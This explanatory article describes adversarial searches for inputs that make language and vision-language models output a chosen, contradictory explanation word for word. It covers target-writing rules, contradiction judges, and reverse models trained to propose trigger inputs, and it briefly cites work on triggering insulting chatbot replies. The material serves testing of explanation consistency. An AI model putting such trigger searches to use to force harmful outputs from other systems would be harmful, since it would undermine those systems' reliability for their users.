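# Searching for inputs that make a language or vision-language model give a chosen explanation

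## What is a search for a chosen explanation?

Some language models, and some models that take images as well as text, give reasons along with their answers. Given a photograph of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", such a model may output "no" and add a sentence about the hot dog and its toppings. A sentence or passage in which a model gives reasons for its own answer is called a natural language explanation. In a search for a chosen explanation, someone writes an explanation in advance, usually one that contradicts what the model has already output, and then looks for an input that makes the model produce it word for word.

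People run such searches to test whether a model's explanations are coherent before anyone relies on them. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) remark in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* that passengers would be unlikely to accept a self-driving car prone to giving the explanation "The car accelerates because there are people crossing the intersection".

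### Tasks where models explain themselves

Much of the work uses natural language inference, a task with short inputs and three possible answers. Each input is a premise and a hypothesis, both usually one sentence long. The right label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither holds. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the SNLI collection of about 570,000 pairs by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph without the photograph. The workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as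 an example of a false one.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had workers add a written reason for each label. One premise describes a man in an orange vest leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, and the worker's reason is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. They also trained models to produce both labels and explanations, using two designs. One predicts the label first and uses it to generate the explanation. The other generates the explanation first and predicts the label from the explanation alone. The second design works because explanations in this collection nearly always reveal the label. A classifier given only the explanation predicted the label correctly in 96.83% of test cases. Anyone who controls the explanation in a model of the second design therefore mostly controls the label.

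With images, the usual task is visual question answering, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues defined in *VQA* (2015) as giving an accurate natural language answer to a free-form question about an image. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected human explanations for such answers and trained a model to write its own. Their model receives the image, the question and its own predicted answer before it writes an explanation. It needs all three because an explanation such as "Because they are Vancouver police" makes sense only with the question "Can these people arrest someone?", the answer "yes" and the police banner visible on the motorcycles.

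Current vision-language models need no special training to explain their answers, since a prompt is enough. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B for an answer and a short reason in a single response, sometimes with the answer first and sometimes with the reason first. One of their tests was visual entailment, where an image takes the place of the premise. When the correct label was contradiction, the Qwen model without further training gave the same label in both orders only 58.1% of the time. A search for an input therefore has to treat the prompt template as part of the model, because an input that produces a given sentence under one template may well fail under the other.

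### The problem in symbols

Write $m$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $e_m(x)$ for the explanation that $m$ generates on $x$. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues divide the input into two parts,

$$x = (x_c, x_v).$$

The context part $x_c$ stays fixed throughout the search, and the variable part $x_v$ is what the search may change. In natural language inference they fix the premise and vary the hypothesis. In visual question answering the image is the context and the question varies. Given a target explanation $e$, the problem is to find an $x_v$ such that

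$$e_m(x_c, x_v) = e.$$

The model's explanation must match $e$ exactly, so a paraphrase does not count. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) call an input that produces a prescribed output a "trigger input".

Whether a given input is a trigger depends on how the model turns probabilities into text. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so that the $i$-th token of the output is

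$$\arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x_c, x_v, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}$ are the tokens generated so far. The same input then always gives the same output, and the equation above has a yes-or-no answer. Under sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probability, almost any sentence has some small chance of appearing. He and Glass therefore set a threshold for that case. In one version, a target counts as hit if the model gives its words an average log-probability at least as high as it gives to the real replies in its test data.

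A literal match is also an awkward thing to search for, because an input that just misses scores no better than one that misses completely. The probabilistic form of the problem replaces the match with a graded quantity:

$$\max_{x_v}\; p(e \mid x_c, x_v), \qquad \log p(e \mid x_c, x_v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(e_i \mid x_c, x_v, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the target. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) make the same replacement in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, where they search for prompts that lead to a given output. They note that the replacement is safe when $p(e \mid x_c, x_v)$ is at least 0.5, because greedy decoding must then produce $e$. The probability of the sentence is a product of token probabilities, none larger than 1, so each must be at least 0.5, and no other token can be more likely than the target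 token at any step.

The converse does not hold, because greedy decoding can produce a sentence with a very low total probability. If every token in a twelve-token sentence is the most probable choice, with probability 0.4, greedy decoding produces the sentence even though its total probability is below 0.00002. Jones and colleagues found that greedy outputs often matched their targets at probabilities far below one half. But a target with a high score can still fail to appear. If one of its tokens has probability 0.40 and a rival token has 0.45, greedy decoding picks the rival, however probable the rest of the sentence is. A search that maximises probability must therefore end by running the model and checking its output. When the model writes its answer before its reason, the probability of $e$ also depends on the answer, so the search has to find an input whose answer leads to the target.

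### One image, two questions

In an example from Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, $x_c$ is an image and $x_v$ is a question about it. When asked "Is there an animal in the image?", the model answers "Yes" and explains, "Because there is a dog in the image." A tester takes the opposite statement, "Because there is no dog in the image", as the target $e$, keeps the image and looks for another question that makes the model give this explanation. When asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?", the model answers "No" and gives exactly the target as its reason. The two explanations form a contradictory pair because they cannot both be true of the same context. At least one of the two answers comes from a faulty decision, or at least one explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

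The two answers are consistent, because an image can contain an animal and no Husky. If the second explanation had been that the dog is a poodle, there would be no problem. A test that compared only the answers would therefore miss the problem. Comparing labels can also suggest a problem where there is none. In an example from e-SNLI, the premise "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and contradicts "There is no person in the park", and "A woman is a person" is a correct explanation in both cases.

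The Husky pair is contradictory only because the image is the same. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" can both be true if they describe different photographs. Bowman and colleagues faced this problem when they built SNLI. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. The team solved this by tying both sentences of a pair to a single scene. Fixing $x_c$ does this for explanations.

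Other pairs of explanations contradict each other whatever inputs led to them. "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" are such a pair, because they state general knowledge and do not refer to any scene. For these pairs, the context part can be empty and the search may change the entire input. They come up often in e-SNLI, partly because the instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues found one such pair in a trained model's outputs for the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model output entailment with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the weaker hypothesis "The guy is outside", it output contradiction with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." The search had kept the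 premise fixed, but the two explanations would be incompatible even without it.

Researchers choose which part of the input is context and which part varies, and some tasks leave more room for this choice than others. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, describe a car that has stopped in traffic. The traffic scene is the context, and only the passenger's wording changes. The reason given is a red light when the passenger asks "Why did you stop?" and a green light when the passenger asks "Why did you decide to stop here?" The choice was less obvious for multiple-choice questions, where they kept the question and the correct option fixed and varied the two wrong options, because rewriting every option could have removed the right answer.

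### How this differs from an ordinary adversarial example

A search for a chosen explanation is an adversarial method in the broad sense, because it looks for inputs that bring out undesired behaviour. The best-known adversarial inputs are instead slightly altered versions of real inputs that a model classifies wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs formed by applying small, worst-case perturbations to examples from a dataset. Given a real input $x$ and a classifier $f$, one looks for an $\tilde{x}$ such that $\|\tilde{x} - x\|$ is small and $f(\tilde{x})$ is wrong. For example, the network may no longer output "panda" for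 an altered picture that still looks like a panda.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that for image networks with random weights and $d$ input dimensions, changing an input $x$ by a length of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to flip the output, which is essentially the smallest change possible. The size of the change matters because, as they observe, changing the output would be trivial if the new picture did not resemble the old one.

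Contradictory explanations do not become trivial in this way. If a model gives incompatible accounts of the same image in response to two questions, something is wrong even if the questions are very different, so the problem does not need the distance term. The Husky question, for example, is not a paraphrase of the animal question. The second answer may be wrong, but it does not have to be.

Some tests of explanations still require a changed input to stay close in meaning to the original. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) swaps words in a question for near-synonyms and rejects any version whose measured similarity to the original falls below 0.8. In one example, a model explains that a skiing woman wears goggles to protect her eyes. When "using" replaces "wearing" in the question, the model explains that she is using a camera. The attack accepts any inconsistency,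 rather than aiming for a particular explanation. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a method that uses yes-or-no follow-up questions, along with the answers that would agree with a model's earlier explanation. This fixes one word of the output in advance, whereas a search for a chosen explanation fixes every word.

Fixing every word of the explanation is a strict requirement. A classifier with three labels has only two wrong outputs for any input. The e-SNLI models have a vocabulary of about 12,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{40}$ different strings of ten tokens, and the search must make the model produce one particular string. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues cite an attack on text summarisers that only required certain words to appear somewhere in the summary. It succeeded 99% of the time with one required word and 37% with three. He and Glass had searched for inputs that make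 dialogue models produce complete insulting sentences, though they succeeded for very few sentences under greedy decoding. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues overlook this work when they write, a year later, that to their knowledge no earlier attack on models of this type had aimed at a complete target sentence.

Without the distance term, a search may return unrealistic inputs. A slightly altered photograph is realistic because the original was, but an input built from scratch has no original to resemble. He and Glass found that their unrestricted searches usually returned ungrammatical text that no real user would type, and for some runs they required a separate language model to assign the input about the same probability as ordinary sentences. For explanations, realism means that the new input could plausibly occur in the task, such as a hypothesis that a person might write about this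 premise or a question that someone might ask about this image. Jang and colleagues judged samples by hand, counting sentences that go against common sense as unnatural but allowing typos and small grammatical slips. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, relies on the program that proposes the inputs to make them realistic, reasoning that a program trained on real examples will mostly write inputs that resemble them.

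### White-box and black-box search

The methods a searcher can use depend on their access to the model. In a white-box search, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change at each position of the input would raise or lower $p(e \mid x_c, x_v)$. In a black-box search, the searcher can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the terms more broadly, by how much an attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the replies to queries. A range of "gray-box" cases lies in between.

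NIST also separates black-box attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who receive only its final decision. This difference affects how someone can search for an explanation. A searcher with token probabilities can compare two candidate inputs by how close each comes to producing the target. A searcher with only the generated text cannot compute $p(e \mid x_c, x_v)$, and each query either returns the target sentence or does not. Jones and colleagues use gradients. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues need only the text that the model under test generates. They first write statements that would contradict an explanation, then look for inputs that make the model produce those statements.

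## How are contradictory target statements written and checked?

For an input $(x_c, x_v)$, the two-step search of Camburu and colleagues, which first lists contradictory statements and then looks for inputs that produce them, runs as follows:

1. Run the model and record its explanation $e$.
2. Write a list $\mathcal{I}_e$ of statements that contradict $e$. Each statement on the list is a target explanation.
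3. For each target, keep the context part $x_c$ and find a new variable part $\hat{x}_v$ that may lead the model to the target. A reverse model, trained to map explanations back to inputs, proposes it.
4. Run the model on $(x_c, \hat{x}_v)$ and record the new explanation.
5. Count a contradictory pair if the new explanation is on the list $\mathcal{I}_e$.

The last step uses the whole list, so an input proposed for one target also succeeds if it produces another. The list therefore both provides the search's targets and defines success. No later step tests whether the two explanations conflict, so a mistake in the list carries over into the count.

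### Deleting "not" and swapping templates

Camburu and colleagues wrote their lists for e-SNLI with two rules. One deletes "not" or the ending "n't" from an explanation, so that "Snowboarding is not done outside" becomes "Snowboarding is done outside". If an explanation contains two negations, the rule produces two targets, each with one negation removed. The rule never inserts a negation, because that might make the sentence ungrammatical. Deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical, because the data splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and removing "n't" leaves "ca".

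The other rule swaps templates. Nobody told the e-SNLI workers to use fixed phrasings, but most of their explanations follow a small number of templates, each associated with one label. Workers often explained an entailment with "X implies Y", a neutral pair with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" and a contradiction with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". Camburu and colleagues collected 13 templates for entailment, six for neutral and nine for contradiction, many with several variants. A program finds the template that an explanation fits, extracts X and Y, and inserts them into the templates of the other two labels. For example, it turns "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep". Only 2.6% of the test set had neither a negation to delete nor a template to swap.

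Their worked example starts from the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park". The explanation is "Dog is a type of animal", which fits the entailment template "X is a type of Y" with X = "dog" and Y = "animal". Inserting these words into the 15 neutral and contradiction templates, with all their variants, gives about 60 targets. Some are listed below, with whether each really contradicts the original.

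| Label of the template | Target explanation | Contradicts "Dog is a type of animal"? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | not all dog are animal | Yes |
| Neutral | dog is not necessarily animal | Yes |
| Neutral | dog does not imply animal | Yes |
| Contradiction | dog is not animal | Yes |
| Contradiction | cannot be dog and animal at the same time | Yes |
| Contradiction | dog is not the same as animal | No |
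| Contradiction | dog and animal are different | No |

Ungrammatical targets can still be useful. A model trained on human sentences is unlikely to output "not all dog are animal", but the reverse model often generates a sensible hypothesis even from a garbled target like this. The model's explanation for that hypothesis may then match a better-formed target on the list.

The last two rows are a more serious problem because both statements are true. A dog is a type of animal, and "dog" and "animal" do not mean the same thing. Two labels exclude each other only for the same premise and hypothesis, and the search changes the hypothesis. Moving an explanation into another label's template therefore does not always create a contradiction, although Camburu and colleagues reason that it should because any two labels exclude each other.

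In one of their published pairs, the premise describes a man talking to two guards while holding a drink. When the hypothesis mentions a prisoner in a prison cafeteria, the model outputs neutral and explains, "The man is not necessarily a prisoner." When the hypothesis is "A prisoner talks to two guards", it outputs entailment and explains, "A man is a prisoner." The two explanations are compatible as descriptions of the scene, because the man could be a prisoner even though the premise doesn't say so. They conflict only if the second is read as a reason for entailment, since it then implies that the premise shows he is a prisoner.

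Camburu and colleagues also suggest swapping explanations between labels in other tasks. For example, a recommender system might advise a user against one film "because X is a horror movie" and recommend another "because Z is a horror movie". Both films may well be horror films, but advising against the first for that reason implies that the user dislikes horror, while recommending the second implies that the user likes it. A check needs the recommendations as well as the explanations to detect this contradiction.

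Other tasks also need their own vocabulary. For a self-driving car, Camburu and colleagues propose swapping "green light" for "red light" and "the road is empty" for "the road is crowded". They accept that someone must adapt the rules to each task, and suggest that a network trained on crowdsourced examples of contradictory explanations might eventually generate the lists.

### Adding negations and replacing words

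Jang and colleagues object that finding templates by hand for each new dataset takes a lot of work, and that the original rules miss contradictions made with antonyms. They instead use three rules that need no dataset-specific templates.

Their negation rule still removes negations, but it also adds them. To keep the grammar correct, it adds a negation only to sentences of the form "A is B", "A are B", "A has B" or "A have B", and only one per sentence. For example, "A dirt bike is a motorbike" becomes "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". The rule adds no negation to sentences with other verbs, such as "A stove heats the room". It also doesn't account for words such as "some". Applied literally, it turns "Some dogs are brown" into "Some dogs are not brown", and both are true.

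The second rule replaces one adjective or adverb with its antonym. The antonyms come from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge that stores each fact as two terms and a relation, such as "dog, DistinctFrom, cat". In one published pair, a person who is good at sports "is considered talented" in the first statement and "is considered untalented" in the second. The rule changes only one word because a second change could weaken or cancel the contradiction. It works only if ConceptNet has an antonym for the word and a program that labels parts of speech recognises the word as an adjective or adverb.

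The third rule replaces a noun with an unrelated one, for example "human" with "plant", using ConceptNet's "Antonym" and "DistinctFrom" relations. It applies only to the last word of a sentence, because the part-of-speech program sometimes mislabelled words in the middle. The rule therefore cannot produce contradictions that require changing the subject or a noun in mid-sentence. It also misses contradictions when ConceptNet lacks the relevant entry. For example, ConceptNet did not list a dog as distinct from a bird, so the rule could not turn "A dog is a dog" into "A dog is a bird". The negation rule can produce "A dog is a bird" from "A dog is not a bird", and Jang and colleagues found a model that output both of these sentences.

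### Pairs that only look contradictory

Replacing a noun produces a contradiction only if the original explanation is affirmative. "A dog is a car" contradicts "A dog is a bike" because nothing is both a car and a bike, but "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike" are both true. Jang and colleagues found that their rules produced such compatible pairs, including "Not all men are teaching science" and "Not all men are teaching biology". They filter out pairs in which both explanations contain a negation.

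Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose a formula for how language models process negation, and it also makes clear why these pairs are compatible. Give each statement a polarity $p$, which is $+1$ if it affirms something and $-1$ if it denies it. Let $m$ be 1 if the two statements are about the same event and 0 if they are not. The relation between them is then

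$$r = m \, p_1 \, p_2.$$

The statements agree if $r = +1$ and contradict if $r = -1$. If $r = 0$, neither implies nor rules out the other. "John did not visit PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA" because the event is the same and the polarities differ. It has no bearing on "John visited PlaceB" because $m$ is 0. Similarly, the statements that the dog is not a car and that it is not a bike deny different things, so their shared polarity does not matter.

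The formula also shows what each rule relies on. Adding or deleting "not" keeps $m$ at 1 and flips one polarity, which guarantees a contradiction for simple sentences about named people and places. Doan and colleagues restrict the formula to such sentences, which excludes statements about "some dogs". Replacing a noun changes the content, so $m$ becomes 0 and the formula predicts no contradiction. "A dog is an animal" and "A dog is a plant" still conflict, because nothing is both an animal and a plant. The rule relies on ConceptNet to supply that fact, which creates a conflict only when both statements are affirmative.

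Filtering out every pair with two negations also removes some real contradictions. "The man is not alone" and "The man is not with anyone" cannot both be true, but the filter removes them because each contains "not". Losing a few pairs like this avoids a large number of false contradictions.

Some false contradictions survive the filter because they contain no negation. One model answered the question "What does a stove do to the place that it's in?" with "warm room" and the explanation "a stove heats the room." With different wrong options on offer, it answered "heat the outside" and gave the explanation "a stove heats the outside." Jang and colleagues list this pair among the detected inconsistencies. The second explanation may be a poor answer, but it doesn't contradict the first, since a stove can heat both. In another pair on their list, one explanation is that hope is the only thing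 that would cause you to feel hope, and the other is that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel fear. These claims are strange but compatible, since one thing could be the only cause of two feelings. In a third pair, about dogs on a beach, one explanation is that "some dogs" implies "multiple dogs", and the other is that it implies "not many dogs". Three dogs would satisfy both.

Errors in ConceptNet produce further false contradictions. The database listed "man" as an antonym of "person", so the noun rule could turn "A doctor is a person" into "A doctor is a man". It also listed "flower" as distinct from "plant", which would make "A rose is a plant" and "A rose is a flower" a contradictory pair. Jang and colleagues inspected a random sample of 3,000 detected pairs by hand and made a list of triplets for the program to ignore. They report finding eight faulty triplets and print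 seven, among them "woman" as an antonym of "person" and "politician" as an antonym of "man". The sample was large enough to catch errors that affect many pairs, but it could easily have missed a triplet that affects only a few. Removing every faulty triplet would still leave the stove pair, because "room" and "outside" really are different places, even though a stove can heat both.

### Matching the output against the list

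Camburu and colleagues require an exact match between the model's output and a listed statement. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can trace a false contradiction back to the rule that produced it. But it misses every contradiction that the model words differently from the list. Suppose a model first explains, "Snowboarding is done outside", and the list contains "Snowboarding is not done outside". If the model then outputs "Snowboarding is an indoor sport", the two explanations clearly conflict, but the search counts this as a failure.

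The matching may have been slightly looser than described. Three of the eight pairs that Camburu and colleagues print could not have come from a strictly literal comparison. For example, "Biker and man are different" is paired with "A biker is a man", but the templates would give "biker is man". The program probably ignored words such as "a" and "the", though the paper does not mention this. Ignoring articles would allow some near misses to match, but it would not help with the indoor sport.

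Exact matching can therefore lower the number of contradictory pairs that a search reports by missing paraphrases, and faulty rules can raise it by adding false contradictions. We can't assume that these errors cancel out, because the number of missed paraphrases depends on how varied the model's wording is, while the number of false contradictions depends on the rules and the database. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand to see whether the new hypotheses were realistic, but they don't estimate how many pairs truly conflict.

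### Classifiers, language models and people as judges

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings rather than wording, since a contradiction often differs from the original by a single word. Yeh and colleagues measured inconsistency in visual question answering by how much an attack lowered the explanations' overlap scores against human-written ones. One of these scores, BLEU, counts matching sequences of words. It would rate "A family is a group of people" and "A family is not a group of people" as very similar, and would give a low score to two compatible explanations with few words in common. Camburu had already found BLEU a poor guide to the quality of explanations. One of her e-SNLI models scored 22.4, almost matching the 22.5 that human explanations scored against each other. But in a sample she checked by hand, only about 35% of the model's explanations were correct even where its label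 was right.

Natural language inference offers a more suitable test, since one of its three labels is contradiction. A classifier can take the original explanation as its premise and the new one as its hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues suggested training a model for this purpose but left it to future work. Such a classifier may do badly on text unlike its training data. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), the inference classifier DeBERTa-v3-large agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 41.6% of pairs, while four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98%. However, the pairs were actions by software agents, and explanations in plain English are much closer to the classifiers' training data. The high agreement among the language models also does not prove that they were right, because they may make the same mistakes.

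Comparing a language model's verdicts with human judgments is a better test of its reliability as a judge. *SMARTER* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether explanations from toxicity classifiers were consistent with their labels. On 150 random samples, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of one of the paper's authors (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But more than 96% of the explanations supported their labels, so the sample can have contained only a few contradictions and is weak evidence on whether the judge would find them.

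Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same model on sets with many more contradictions. On SICK, a collection of short sentence pairs, the model found 94.4% of the contradictions, and 95.5% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. On claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, the figures fell to 83.1% and 79.4%. Of the contradictions that occur naturally between Wikipedia passages, it found 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that take some reasoning to spot.

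On SICK, 19 of the judge's 20 false alarms came from neutral pairs, in which neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, such as "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike". The judge also missed contradictions between passages from documents, typically where the two were identical apart from one name or number. It mentioned the difference in its written reasons but treated it as immaterial. This weakness is worrying for checking target explanations, because the antonym and noun rules produce targets that differ from the original in one word.

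Small models can also have trouble with negation. Doan and colleagues tested seven open models on pairs like the one about John and his visits. Three scored above 85% on every test, but the other four stayed below 60% when the two sentences were about different events. Models like those four would be unreliable judges of the pairs that Jang and colleagues had to filter out. When a contradiction emerges only from several statements taken together, a model's ability to reason may matter more than its size. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models inconsistent sets of relations between places on a fictional map. GPT-4o detected the inconsistency 15% of the time, and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, detected it 99% of the time. Most e-SNLI explanations are a single sentence, but current models often give longer ones.

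Even a good judge raises many false alarms when contradictions are rare. On SICK, Zahweh and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 20 of the 600 pairs that were not contradictions, or about 3.3%. Suppose a search produces 10,000 pairs of explanations, 100 of them contradictory. At the same error rates, the judge would flag 94 of the 100 but also about 330 of the other 9,900, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be contradictions. The share would be even lower if most of the non-contradictory pairs were neutral.

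*CLASH* (2026) handles this problem in collections of policy documents with two checks. A small language model first flags every pair of statements that might conflict. It catches 92% to 100% of the contradictions, but only 9% to 36% of the pairs it flags are real contradictions. A second check examines each flagged pair along with the five clauses on either side of each statement. Without this surrounding text, a general rule can seem to contradict a clause elsewhere because the rule's exception, in the next sentence, is missing. In a search for contradictory explanations, the context part corresponds to this surrounding text, so a judge should receive the premise or image along with the two explanations.

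Human raters do not settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, used a set of unusually contentious inference pairs, each labelled by 100 people. "Contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs. None of these was unanimous, and on average 62% of the raters chose that label. In one pair, the premise is that a man donates "not everything but a lot of the material", and the hypothesis is that he donates all of it. Eleven of the 100 raters did not call this a contradiction. Chan and colleagues suggest that the two statements could be reconciled if he gives everything he has but more is needed.

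These disagreements limit how well any automatic judge can score. Chan and colleagues tested 13 language models, and the best, Gemma-4-31B, matched the most common human label on 75% of all the pairs. It matched on 94% of the pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed, and on all of the pairs where at least 90% agreed. The strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family did slightly worse on the same three sets, at 71%, 92% and 98%. A current language model is therefore a good judge of short English sentences in clear cases, and many of its remaining errors are on pairs that people also disagree about. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which concerns answers based on conflicting sources, human auditors agreed less about contradiction than about anything else they rated, and a language model matched their verdicts on it 88.5% of the time.

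Some of the disagreement comes from how contradiction is defined. Chan and colleagues call two sentences contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together, while a stricter definition requires that they cannot both be true. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" might count under the looser definition but not under the stricter one, since she may be buying it for her colleagues. The stove pair does not meet the stricter definition and is doubtful even under the looser one. Anyone who replaces exact matching with a human or automatic judge has to choose a definition and write it into the instructions, and that choice will change the number of pairs counted as contradictory.

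*Cross-Examiner* asks yes-or-no questions, so it only has to check whether the answer matches the expected one, rather than compare two explanations. The harder part is writing a question that could expose a contradiction and working out the expected answer. In the best version of the method, 45% of attempts produced a question that at least two of three human raters gave full marks, and 30% produced no usable question or expected answer.

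## How does a trained reverse model propose inputs?

It is hard to find an input that makes a language model give a chosen explanation, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. But running the model is easy, and each run gives an input that is known to produce a particular explanation. For example, if the model responds to the hypothesis "An animal is in the park" with the explanation "Dog is a type of animal", then that hypothesis is a correct answer for that explanation. A searcher can run the model on many thousands of ordinary inputs, record the outputs, and train a second model, called the reverse model, to predict the input from the output.

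Write $q$ for the reverse model. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\sum_{(x_c,\,x_v)} \log q\big(x_v \mid x_c,\, e_m(x_c, x_v)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the recorded inputs. The searcher pays for this training once. Each new target then costs one generation from $q$ and one run of the original model to check the result. Jang and colleagues timed a search of this kind on a single model with two different sets of rules for writing targets. One set produced about 24 million targets and took ten days, and the other produced 88,000 and took 40 minutes. That is about 28 targets per second in the first case and 37 in the second.

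A reverse model in this sense differs from a reverse language model, which *BayesPrompt* (2026) defines as a model that reads text from right to left. It predicts each token from the tokens that follow it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n).$$

A reverse model must be trained separately on reversed text, because a forward model can't be rearranged into one. If that text comes from the web, the reverse model learns what usually precedes a passage in human writing. The aim of searching for contradictory explanations is to find peculiarities of one particular model, so the reverse model should be trained on that model's outputs.

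### RevExpl

Camburu and colleagues' reverse model, RevExpl, takes a premise and an explanation and outputs a hypothesis. It has the same design as the e-SNLI model it reverses, with recurrent networks that read the premise and explanation and another that generates the hypothesis word by word. On test data, RevExpl reproduced the original hypothesis exactly in 32.78% of cases.

RevExpl can be useful despite that seemingly low figure, because a search does not need the original hypothesis. Many hypotheses can lead to the same explanation. With the premise "A dog is in the park", the explanation "Dog is a type of animal" would suit "An animal is in the park", "There is an animal outside" and "An animal is at a park", but only the one that a crowd worker wrote counts as correct in the test. In the search results, an average of 1.93 different hypotheses led to each distinct pair of contradictory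 explanations.

The 32.78% was also measured on ordinary explanations. In a search, RevExpl receives targets such as "Eat implies sleep", which may have no original hypothesis. The figure therefore shows that RevExpl learned how explanations relate to hypotheses, but is a poor guide to how often the model's proposals will work.

RevExpl mostly proposed realistic hypotheses, as Camburu expected of a program trained on real examples. She and her colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand and judged 82 realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training."

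In their 2023 version, Jang and colleagues replaced the recurrent networks with T5-base, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They judged 80% to 84% of the new hypotheses natural, depending on the model under test. The two teams used different raters and criteria, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign that the stronger model made the proposals much more realistic.

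Their examples also show that a reverse model tends to put a word from the target explanation into the input, and the model under test then builds its explanation around that word. For a premise about cultivating a watery field with a water buffalo, the reverse model proposed the hypothesis "Two people are using a plant", and the model under test explained, "A water buffalo is a plant." In the multiple-choice pair about someone who is good at sports, the reverse model supplied "untalented" as one of the wrong options, and the model under test chose that option.

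### Rewarding inputs that work

Training on recorded pairs teaches a reverse model to imitate the input recorded with each output. It gives no credit for a different input that would have worked equally well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, added a second stage of training that rewards such inputs. Their Reverse Dialogue Generator takes a sentence that a chatbot should output and writes a message intended to produce it. They treated the chatbot, a model trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, as a black box.

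They first sent the chatbot 160,000 tweets, recorded the replies and trained the generator to predict each tweet from its reply. They then continued with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The generator samples several messages for a target, the chatbot replies to each, and the algorithm makes the messages that earned high rewards more probable. The reward is the similarity between the reply $O$ and the target $O^*$,

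$$R = \cos(\bar{e}_O, \bar{e}_{O^*}),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the vectors that represent the words in a sentence. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. This reward needs only the text of the reply and, unlike an exact match, it can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

Liu and colleagues sent the trained generator's 50 or 200 most probable messages to the chatbot and kept the best. They tested the generator on 200 real tweets in each of three length groups. The table gives the average similarity between the chatbot's reply and the target. "Original message" is the tweet that a person had answered with the target sentence.

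| Words in target | Original message | Generator after first stage | Generator after both stages | Best of 50 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.439 | 0.446 | 0.486 | 0.599 | 0.621 |
| 4–6 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
| 7–10 | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.588 | 0.709 | 0.726 |

Reinforcement learning raised the similarity by 0.03 to 0.04, and trying 50 messages instead of one raised it by a further 0.11 to 0.12. So the generator was mainly useful for producing many plausible candidates, which could then be checked against the chatbot's replies to find the ones that worked.

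The longest targets have the highest scores, although a long sentence should be harder to reproduce. Scores also rise with target length for the original messages, which nobody designed to produce the target. This rise probably comes from the measure, since averages over many words tend to resemble each other.

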